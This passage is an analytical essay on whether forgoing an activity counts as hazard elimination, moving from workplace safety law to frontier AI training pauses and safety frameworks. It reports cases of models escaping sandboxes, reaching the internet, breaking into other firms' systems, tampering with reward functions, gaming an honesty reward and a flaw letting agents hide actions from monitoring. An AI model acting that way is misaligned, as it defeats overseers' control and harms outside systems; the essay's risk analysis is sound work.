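| Work at Height Regulations 2005 | Working elsewhere first | It continues, if necessary at height |
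| NT WorkSafe's code | Not introducing the hazard first | It normally continues |

### What "reasonably practicable" means

Most of these duties apply only so far as is "reasonably practicable". The leading case on the phrase is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1949. Mr Edwards, a miner, died when a section of underground roadway collapsed on him. His widow sued, and the Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that an owner who broke this duty could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach had not been reasonably practicable.

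Lord Justice Asquith described weighing the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner is excused only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less the cost should count. The court found for Mrs Edwards.

Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an employer can decline a safety measure if its cost, C, is greater than the value of the harm it prevents, B. Under the Edwards test, the employer can decline it only if C is greater than k × B, where k is some number above one. Suppose a barrier costs £30,000 and is likely to prevent injuries valued at £15,000. It fails the cost-benefit test, but the employer still has to install it unless a ratio of two to one is "gross" for that kind of risk.

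The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, calls k the "proportion factor". HSE has no formula for k. It believes k should rise with the risk, but admits that no authoritative case law settles the question. It also thinks the comparison should give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each.

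The costs include installing and maintaining the measure and any production lost as a direct result. HSE disregards whether an individual firm can afford the measure and whether a particular project is financially viable, so a struggling company owes its workers the same protection as a rich one.

*Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in the safety magazine SHP, criticises HSE's reading, noting that Edwards was a personal injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predates the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which HSE enforces. The European Commission argued that letting employers plead disproportionate cost was incompatible with the 1989 directive, but the European Court of Justice dismissed its case in 2007.

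Edwards was about supports for a roadway. The court did not have to decide whether the Board should have closed the roadway, let alone stopped mining coal.

### Whether the duty can require an employer to stop

The 1953 House of Lords case *Latimer v AEC* came closer to that question. A storm flooded a factory and left the floor slippery with water and oil. The firm spread all the sawdust it had, but Mr Latimer slipped on an untreated patch. The trial judge thought the firm should have shut that part of the works. The House of Lords disagreed, because the danger was not serious enough for a prudent employer to have closed the factory. But the judges treated closure as a serious option, and a worse floor might have required it. Their decision on this point concerned the general duty of care in negligence, not the words "reasonably practicable".

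Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, explains the statutory phrase in *How to determine what is reasonably practicable* (2013). It advises that if an employer has examined every affordable control and still faces a significant risk of serious injury or illness, it may be reasonable to require the employer to eliminate the risk by stopping the activity. Like the University of Aberdeen, Safe Work Australia here uses "eliminate" for giving something up.

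The rule on ability to pay can have the same result. Suppose a small foundry needs an extraction system that costs more than it earns in a year, and the cost isn't grossly disproportionate to the risk from the fumes. Lack of money doesn't excuse the foundry from installing the system. According to Safe Work Australia, a business that cannot afford a required control should not engage in the activity. The owner therefore has no lawful way to keep the foundry open, even though the law never orders it to close.

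A worked example in another guideline, Safe Work Australia's *The meaning of 'reasonably practicable'*, shows how much this differs from the ordinary case. A company stamps metal components on a press, and workers change the heavy dies by hand. They could lose fingers in the machine or injure their backs. Stopping the stamping would eliminate all of these risks, but the guideline rejects this as "not a realistic alternative" because the company can't manufacture its goods without it. Instead, the company buys a computerised machine that eliminates manual die changes and lets the company keep stamping. The machine costs more than adding guards to the old press, but it also reduces noise and raises efficiency.

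HSE is more protective of the business as a whole. If a firm could not achieve the "very essence or ethos" of its business without a particular design, HSE says that it could not block the undertaking by rejecting that design. HSE could only ask how to reduce the design's risks. It expects such cases to be rare, since most businesses can achieve their purpose in several ways.

HSE's 2001 policy document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* still suggested a limit: a yearly risk of death above about one in 1,000 for workers, or one in 10,000 for members of the public, is generally intolerable whatever the benefits. Barring exceptional circumstances, operators would have to reduce such a risk or give up the activity. Inspectors can also issue a prohibition notice, which halts an activity that threatens serious injury until the employer has fixed the problem.

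The duty can therefore require an employer to stop the activity, but usually as a last resort. A regulator normally considers closure only after the employer has tried or costed everything else and the remaining risk is still serious. An employer working down the hierarchy considers elimination first, and this difference in timing suggests that abandoning the activity is not simply the top level of the hierarchy.

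### The argument for counting abandonment as elimination

The inclusive view, on which giving up an activity is the purest form of elimination, runs as follows.

1. Elimination means removing a hazard at its source, so that no exposure can occur.
2. The source of the hazard is the activity.
3. If nobody carries out the activity, the hazard does not arise and nobody can meet it.
4. Giving up the activity is therefore elimination. It is the purest kind because it brings in no substitute process with hazards of its own.

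This view has some official support. NT WorkSafe's code describes a range of ways to control a risk, with stopping the activity at one extreme and giving people instructions at the other. Jensen's definition of elimination, which includes never creating a hazard, also seems to cover a project that never starts.

The second step is the weakest, because the source of a hazard is sometimes a substance or object that outlasts the activity. When a company stops making a toxic chemical, the chemical already in its tanks remains a hazard until someone removes it. The fourth step leaves out what people lose when the activity ends. A hospital that gave up chemotherapy would protect its pharmacists from the drugs but leave its patients with untreated cancer. HSE's rule for safety measures that move risks elsewhere is useful in such cases. If a measure transfers the same hazard to other people, HSE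 deducts their added risk from the benefit. If it creates a different hazard that is worse even when properly controlled, HSE says the employer should not introduce it.

### The argument for treating it as a prior decision

The opposing view is that a control presupposes an activity.

1. A control modifies the risk that an activity carries.
2. An activity that nobody undertakes carries no risk to modify.
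3. Giving up an activity is therefore not a control at any level. It settles whether to run the risk at all, and the hierarchy applies only once the answer is yes.

The international principles of radiation protection have long begun with justification, which means that nobody should introduce a practice that exposes people to radiation unless it does more good than harm. Optimisation comes second, and requires keeping the doses from a justified practice as low as reasonably achievable. A regulator could refuse to allow a radioactive toy however well the manufacturer shielded it, because the toy's benefits don't justify any dose.

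Justification involves weighing the benefits of a practice, which the hierarchy of controls leaves out. The hierarchy ranks measures by how reliably they protect people, so if closing down were one of the measures, it would always rank first. Every employer would then have to begin each assessment by explaining why the firm should exist, and would soon do so without thinking.

A defender of the inclusive view can object that the first premise would also rule out accepted controls. Z590.3 and the Australian code count building a factory without a noisy machine as a control, even though the noise never existed. But the premise requires an activity, not an existing hazard. The factory does exist, and the designers' choice changes the risk of working in it, so the premise does not rule out this case.

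A more practical worry is that if the decision whether to go ahead is separate, nobody may take responsibility for it. Safety staff may assume that the board has already considered the question, while the board assumes that safety staff would object if the risk were too great. Under the inclusive view, whoever carries out the assessment at least has stopping as one of the options to consider.

On balance, the prior-decision view fits ISO's vocabulary and the pattern of the law better. The inclusive view is right about the physical result in many cases, since a hazard that never exists can't hurt anyone, but it is wrong about the kind of judgement involved. Choosing between two ways to clean a metal part is largely technical, whereas giving up the part means deciding how much it is worth and to whom.

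### Asbestos, work at height and mirror bacteria

With asbestos, removing the hazard and giving up the activity can each happen without the other. If the owner of an office building has the asbestos insulation taken out, which is elimination, the hazard is gone from the building and the tenants can go on using the offices. If the owner closes the building instead, the office work stops but the asbestos stays in the walls, where it may harm trespassers or, years later, a demolition crew. The inclusive view's second premise is false here because the source of the hazard is the material rather than the office work.

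Removal isn't automatically the better choice, either. Stripping out asbestos releases fibres, so contractors work inside sealed enclosures and wear respirators. British practice is generally to leave material in place if it is in good condition and unlikely to be disturbed. HSE's rule on transferred risk explains why. Both groups face the same hazard, so the contractors' exposure counts against the benefit to the tenants. Britain's 1999 ban on white asbestos ended the trade in new material but did not deal with the asbestos already in people's walls. Builders continued to build, using substitutes.

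Moving work to the ground is the easiest case to classify, because both views count it as elimination. A window cleaner who replaces a ladder with a long water-fed pole can no longer fall from a ladder, and the windows still get clean. Safe Work Australia compares working on the ground with edge barriers, which only make a fall less likely, and nets, which only make it less harmful. The pole brings its own hazards, such as strained shoulders and contact with overhead power lines. Not cleaning the windows would remove those too, but the Work at Height Regulations don't require that, and few people would describe it as making window cleaning safer.

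Mirror bacteria are much harder to classify. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which no one has made, would have the opposite handedness throughout. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists argued in the journal *Science* that no one should make one unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules and might fail to detect a mirror microbe. The viruses that infect bacteria would probably be unable to attack it. The scientists feared lethal infections in people, animals and plants across many ecosystems. They thought such an organism was probably at least a decade away.

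The scientists also considered controls lower in the hierarchy and found them insufficient. They recommended against creating even mirror organisms with engineered biocontainment, such as dependence on a nutrient that doesn't occur in nature, because such safeguards might fail or somebody might deliberately undo them. In ISO's terms, this is avoiding a risk by not starting the activity.

Whether the proposal not to create mirror bacteria also counts as elimination depends on the purpose of creating them. One reason to want mirror bacteria is that they could produce mirror-image molecules, some of which may make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can already synthesise many such molecules without living cells, and the scientists did not propose to restrict that work. The proposal therefore removes a hazard while leaving a drug maker's purpose largely intact,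 but a laboratory that aims to build a mirror cell would have to give up its project.

Reasonable practicability gives that laboratory's regulator limited help. Asquith's test would mean weighing a possible catastrophe of unknown probability against the loss of one line of research, and the laboratory would struggle to show that the loss was grossly disproportionate to the risk. But building a mirror cell is the very essence of the undertaking, and HSE says it could not refuse in that situation. Occupational safety law developed to make work safer, and it gives weak guidance on whether a whole line of work should exist. The scientists addressed their recommendation to funders and governments as well as to laboratories.

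The proposal also depends on people more than redesigning a process does. The window cleaner's pole protects the cleaner whatever other firms do, whereas a laboratory that declines to make mirror bacteria protects nobody if another laboratory makes them and they escape. The hazard is wholly absent for now, as it would be under elimination, but it will stay absent only if every group with the necessary skill keeps declining. In that respect the proposal resembles an administrative control, which relies on people following a rule. Compliance becomes harder to ensure as the techniques get cheaper.

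## Whether forgoing a training run eliminates the hazard

Whether forgoing a training run eliminates the hazard depends on what one takes the hazard to be. The decision looks like elimination because a developer can't lose control of a model it never trained, and no one can steal or misuse weights that don't exist. Similarly, a laboratory that declines to make mirror bacteria can't release any.

### The argument in premises

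1. The hazard is the trained model.
2. Without the training run, the model does not exist.
3. Removing a hazard at its source, so that no exposure can occur, is elimination.
4. Forgoing the training run therefore eliminates the hazard.

The premise about elimination follows NIOSH's definition, but it holds only if the developer can still achieve the purpose of the training run. A developer that gives up both the run and its purpose has avoided a risk rather than eliminated a hazard. For example, if a developer wants a tool to find bugs in its own code and already has a small model that will do, skipping a large run removes a hazard and keeps the purpose. If it wanted the most capable model in the world, skipping the run would mean giving up that aim, which is avoidance.

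Forgoing a training run prevents only the set of weights that run would have produced. A developer that skips a round of reinforcement learning may already hold a capable model. In August 2026, OpenAI was holding back large reinforcement learning runs for future versions of a model called Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra itself was almost ready for release. Cancelling those runs would have prevented the later versions without changing Astra.

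The most doubtful premise is that the trained model is the hazard. The definition of a hazard doesn't settle how much to include, and the hazard could be at least four things: one developer's weights, the training process, the capability wherever it exists, or the system in use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find it unclear which hazardous events developers should identify in a frontier AI system. They ask, for instance, whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who would decide.

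### Four candidates for the hazard

The argument that forgoing a training run eliminates the hazard works best for one developer's weights. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed a run mainly to improve the security around the weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developer intends). A thief who broke in during the delay could not steal the new model, but could still steal older ones.

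Training can also do harm before the model is finished. During reinforcement learning, a half-trained model may run code and use software tools, and it can reach systems outside its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The following month, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) attack its own research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet.

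The content of the training matters too. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a large model on 80 real reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks and scoring rules) where a model could score well by cheating. In cybersecurity simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and to give advice on making bioweapons in order to satisfy a grader. The researchers chose flawed environments on purpose, so the experiment shows that such training can produce this behavior, but not how often it does.

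Forgoing a training run removes all of the hazard from the training process, but a developer can remove some of that hazard and still train its model. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults and reinstated them only after staff had fixed them. Removing tasks that reward cheating is closer to inherently safer design than to forgoing the run.

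If the hazard is a capability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, one developer's decision not to train a model can't remove that capability from existing models or stop others from developing it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a capability that one company forgoes could well appear elsewhere within a year.

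People usually encounter a model as part of a system that also includes the surrounding software, the tools the model can use and the staff who supervise it. Forgoing a training run leaves existing systems in operation, and an operator can make a system more dangerous by connecting the same model to more tools.

Forgoing a training run might even keep a worse-behaved model in service. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security infrastructure when given very hard hacking tasks. With its production safeguards off, the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a test of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Without Astra, customers would have kept using Sol. However, these are OpenAI's own tests, and Astra is also much better at attacking software,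 so the results don't show that training it lowered the overall risk.

| Candidate hazard | Does it need this run? | What remains if the developer forgoes the run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer's weights | Yes | The developer's earlier models | Elimination, for as long as the developer doesn't train the model |
| The training process | Yes | Other runs, tests and internal use | Elimination, though a safer process might remove part of the hazard and keep the run |
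| The capability wherever it exists | No | Existing models and rivals' future ones | No elimination; at most, the capability arrives later or in fewer models |
| The system in use | Only in part | Every system that runs on an existing model | No elimination; the new model doesn't become part of any system |

For outsiders, the hazards that matter are usually the capability and the system in use, and forgoing a training run eliminates neither. A hospital worried about cyberattacks, for example, has little reason to care whose weights the attacker uses.

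### Where writers on AI safety put the decision

No published work appears to place the decision whether to train a model in the hierarchy of controls. Feakins and colleagues come close, writing that "the first line of defence within risk management is to eliminate hazards." But they add that elimination may not always be possible, particularly because frontier AI development is so complex, and then discuss risk reduction.

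Their examples assume that training goes ahead. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer but leaves some risk that users will trick it into harmful ones. Another is a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trace this knowledge to the pre-training data, which they consider too large for a developer to design the problem out completely. They don't discuss the option of not training the model, which would design it out.

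The omission is surprising because the paper's main criticism of other researchers is that they start too late. Those researchers write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, and mostly ask whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues want developers to consider hazards from the beginning, which includes considering the possible harms of a new type of model before building it. Managers who did so might decide not to build it.

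*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adapts the three steps of ISO/IEC Guide 51. It orders safety measures by where they act, from the data to the model, the surrounding system and the wider ecosystem. Even the first measures, those on training data, apply only if there is a training run.

The campaign group PauseAI ranks the decision on its own scale, which does not refer to workplace safety. *4 Levels of AI safety regulation* argues that regulation protects people better the earlier it applies. It ranks four kinds of rules from least to most protective: those on usage, deployment, training runs, and hardware and algorithms.

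PauseAI reasons partly that rules on usage depend on compliance by potentially millions of users, whereas rules on deployment depend on a much smaller group of developers. Rules on training also prevent accidents inside the laboratory, at least among developers that obey them. This supports ranking training decisions above release decisions. But PauseAI ranks control of hardware higher still, because a developer that has the chips and the algorithms can break a rule against training.

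### The means of training remain

A developer that forgoes a training run still has its chips, data and methods. It could start the same run next month, so a critic could argue that the developer has only deferred the hazard.

Elimination in a workshop can also be reversed, since the workshop can always buy more benzene. But a workshop that has changed its machining so that parts come out clean has no use for solvent unless it undoes that change. A developer that postpones a training run may have changed only the date, so it may have less to undo. The developer's position is closer to Bayer's in February 2011, when the company's MIC unit was almost ready to restart.

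Waiting could even increase the eventual hazard, since better algorithms and more chips might make the postponed model more capable than the one first planned. But safeguards can also improve in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the purpose of slowing down is to have capabilities advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. Even a temporary deferral therefore has some value if the developer uses the time well.

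### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

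OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Smaller-scale training and testing continued during the pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, though some environments were still awaiting manual review. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, notes that neither company was fully pausing; each had stopped only the parts of its work that it could not yet trust.

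OpenAI paused training again in September, after its research model reached the internet, and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a review. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

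On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of a pre-training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, as Lotz (2026) also reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and safeguards, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January. Smaller-scale research continued, and he expected it to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

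Estimates of what the delay achieved differ widely. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are so close together. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the model used by his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Both could be right, since a company may lose much of its lead in six weeks while other research, at Anthropic and elsewhere, continues.

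Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland expects that keeping this promise for as long as AI is accelerating its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A standing rule isn't directly comparable with a single postponement, but the forecast suggests that an administrative rule about existing models could delay a capability more than forgoing a training run for six weeks would.

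Outsiders also have trouble confirming that the delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Its author still believes that the schedule moved, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training other models and would have spent the time on later training anyway. Another replies that an employee would expose a sham. The delay thus resembles an administrative control, because it depends on the company's word, with some support from securities law and potential whistleblowers.

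### Cancelled, postponed, interrupted and deleted

All of these pauses were postponements or interruptions, not cancellations. On the day of the decision, a cancelled run and a postponed one may look the same from outside, because neither produces new weights. They differ in what the developer keeps ready. If it has reserved the chips, prepared the data and set a new date, the hazard will return unless someone decides otherwise.

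A run that stops midway leaves a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. A checkpoint from early in pre-training may be of little use to anyone, but one from late in reinforcement learning is a working model with most of the finished model's skills, and the developer has to guard it just as closely. In August, OpenAI paused certain training for Astra, but it still had a model that it believed might be capable of critical cyberattacks.

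Deleting a trained model removes a hazard that already exists. Exposure has usually begun by then, because staff have tested the model and perhaps used it. Deletion works only if no other copy exists, so it fails once the developer has published the weights or someone has stolen them. The developer also still has what it learned from the run and any other models it trained on the deleted model's output.

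Anthropic came closest to deletion in February 2026, during reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview. Staff noticed that the model was writing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned and adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. They discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint that predated this behaviour, and changed the environments to keep the model from learning it again. This is a better example of elimination than any of the longer pauses, because Anthropic removed an unwanted behaviour at its source and still completed the work. But it relied on staff recognising the behaviour in time.

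| Decision | What remains | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the run | Chips, data and methods, but no new weights | The developer doesn't start a similar run |
| Postpone the run | The same, with preparations in place | The developer has adequate safeguards by the new date |
| Stop the run midway | A checkpoint, which may be a working model | Staff guard the checkpoint and don't resume too early |
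| Delete the model | Knowledge from the run, and any copies | Staff find and destroy every copy |

### The benefits that are lost too

Amodei objects in his September essay that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits". He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

This objection bears on whether the developer should take the measure, not on how to classify it, because a measure can eliminate a hazard and still sacrifice too much. The loss is also smaller than the value of AI as a whole. Forgoing one run loses the next model's advantage over those already available, and postponing the run only delays that advantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone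 does their job. The size of the benefits therefore needs as much scrutiny as the risk.

Some of the benefits lost by forgoing a model are reductions in risk. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's maintainers had corrected the code in February but did not release a new version until after OpenAI disclosed the flaw. A developer that forgoes a more capable model may leave similar flaws for others to find. However, attackers can also use such a model to find flaws, so the net effect depends on who gets it first and how quickly defenders install fixes.

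A developer may also be able to get much of the benefit of a frontier model by substituting a less hazardous one. For example, a model that only predicts the shapes of proteins might do the job a drug company wanted a frontier model for, without being able to attack a computer network.

### When a rival may train instead

If one developer forgoes a training run, others may still train a similar model, which would expose the public to much the same capability. The first developer's restraint might even encourage them to do so. The effect on total risk depends on how other developers respond.

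Suppose that a developer's model would add 1% to the risk of a catastrophe, and that a less careful rival's model would add 1.5%. The rival trains with probability 0.7 if the developer trains and 0.8 if the developer abstains, perhaps because it sees a gap in the market. Adding the risks, which is accurate enough when they are this small, gives:

- if the developer trains: 1% + 0.7 × 1.5% = 2.05%
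- if the developer abstains: 0.8 × 1.5% = 1.2%

Abstaining reduces the risk by 0.85 percentage points, even though the rival is less careful and becomes more likely to train.

Now suppose that the market has room for only one such model. The rival trains only if the developer abstains, again with probability 0.8:

- if the developer trains: 1%
- if the developer abstains: 0.8 × 1.5% = 1.2%

This time abstaining increases the risk by 0.2 percentage points.

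More generally, let d be the risk from the developer's model and r the risk from the rival's. Let p be the probability that the rival trains if the developer trains, and q the probability that it trains if the developer abstains. The total risk is d + p × r in the first case and q × r in the second, so abstaining reduces the risk whenever

(q − p) × r < d.

The left side is the extra risk from the rival's response. HSE's rule on transferred risk would deduct it from the benefit of abstaining. With the figures above, abstaining helps unless it raises the rival's probability of training by more than about 0.67. If the rival is almost certain to train anyway, abstaining hardly changes what it does, so the rival is a poor reason for the developer to train too.

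As long as q is above zero, some risk from the rival remains, and the developer can't eliminate the capability alone. But the rival cancels the reduction in risk only if it largely takes the developer's place.

People disagree about which situation applies to frontier AI. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic's decision not to stop alone. He supposes that things have an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance if another company does. If another company were certain to take Anthropic's place, stopping alone would double the risk from 20% to 40%. If the chance of replacement were below one half, stopping would reduce the risk.

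A developer's restraint might also slow its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", though he thinks a leading company can also pull others towards safer practices. If abstaining lowered the rival's probability of training from 0.7 to 0.5 in the first example, the total risk would fall from 2.05% to 0.75%.

Nobody has reliable values for any of these quantities. Developers also have a commercial interest in believing that a rival would replace them and be less careful, because both beliefs are reasons to go ahead with a training run.

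### Proposals for collective abstention

If both developers in the example abstain, the risk from their two models falls to zero. An agreement could in principle achieve this without anyone having to guess how a rival will respond. *How to not build AGI*, part of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, argues that competition makes it very difficult for any party to stop alone, so governments would have to stop companies, and agreements between governments would have to stop governments.

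Aguirre proposes limiting computation, because large training runs need scarce, expensive chips that only a few companies can supply. He measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Developers would report models that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A hard cap, initially 10²⁷ FLOP, would apply to the total computation behind any model's output, and a separate cap would limit how fast a model could run.

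The chips could help enforce the limits. A chip might connect only to others on an approved list, or might need a new licence after a certain amount of computation. A limit on its own is a rule, and so an administrative control. A chip that stops working without a licence is an engineering control, though someone would still have to decide when to issue the licence.

*Keep the Future Human* acknowledges the cap's weaknesses. As chips improve, smaller and smaller groups of chips will be able to exceed the cap, so regulators will have to watch more owners. Better algorithms will also let developers build more capable models within the cap. If algorithms halved the computation needed for a given capability every year (an invented rate), after three years a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and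 they would face objections about privacy and surveillance.

In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft international agreement on a similar basis. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. The researchers thought the measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them then. They acknowledged that the political will did not exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

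Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He favours slowing down instead, and seeks coordination with China on safety while keeping American export controls. UA.News reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

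Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long alignment will take. He doubts that researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two. He thinks they need many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and concludes that making the risk very small probably requires an international deal. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing to China.

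## How company frameworks and laws treat the decision not to train

An employer who follows the hierarchy of controls first asks how to remove the hazard, and needs a reason before moving on to ventilation, rules or respirators. Under most written rules for frontier AI, the developer instead trains a model, tests it and adds safeguards, and considers stopping only if the safeguards aren't good enough.

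Most rules on when to halt development or deployment come from the developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks. In a typical framework, the developer names a dangerous capability in advance, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, then tests its models for it and tightens security and safeguards when a model comes close to having it. Eight of the twelve include conditions for halting development, and nine include conditions for halting deployment. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions for deployment only, and Cohere has none for either.

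### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it would stay below them. "In the extreme", they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep risks below the thresholds.

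The commitments therefore make the decision not to train or release a model the last step, after thresholds and mitigations. They cover development, so a company could apply them before a training run if it foresaw that no mitigation would work. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could enforce the commitments.

The frameworks word the last step differently. Microsoft will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, will pause work on further capabilities if it can't reach the necessary level of security. Meta will stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", a model that only matched what a rival already offered might not meet the condition.

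The American start-up Magic will halt development if its models pass certain benchmark scores before it has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, and it won't resume until the tests are ready. Magic would therefore stop because it couldn't yet assess the risk, whereas the other conditions require the developer to have found a risk that it can't control.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing, and often left it unclear who would make the final decision. Under the criteria, a developer should commit to pausing if it cannot achieve the controls required for a given level of risk. This puts a pause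 late in the process, so even these critics don't expect a developer to consider abstention first.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic had one of the most specific pledges. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that crossed a capability threshold needed a matching security standard. If Anthropic could not meet that standard, even through interim measures, it would delete the model's weights. It would also compare any model in pre-training with the one that needed stronger security, and pause training if the new model's capabilities were comparable or greater.

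Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this pledge. Anthropic argued that total risk depends on every developer. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong mitigations, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separated what it would do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said it could not follow the recommendations alone.

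The new policy commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. In February, Anthropic defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
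- **Competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

This leaves out what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that clear evidence of a lead will be hard to find. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

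A pause by one developer increases total risk only if a less careful rival largely takes its place. The argument about rivals therefore justifies an exception for that case better than it justifies dropping the general pledge. Anthropic conceded in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". A defender could reply that the company can't recognise that case in time, and that a pledge with a large exception would have misled people.

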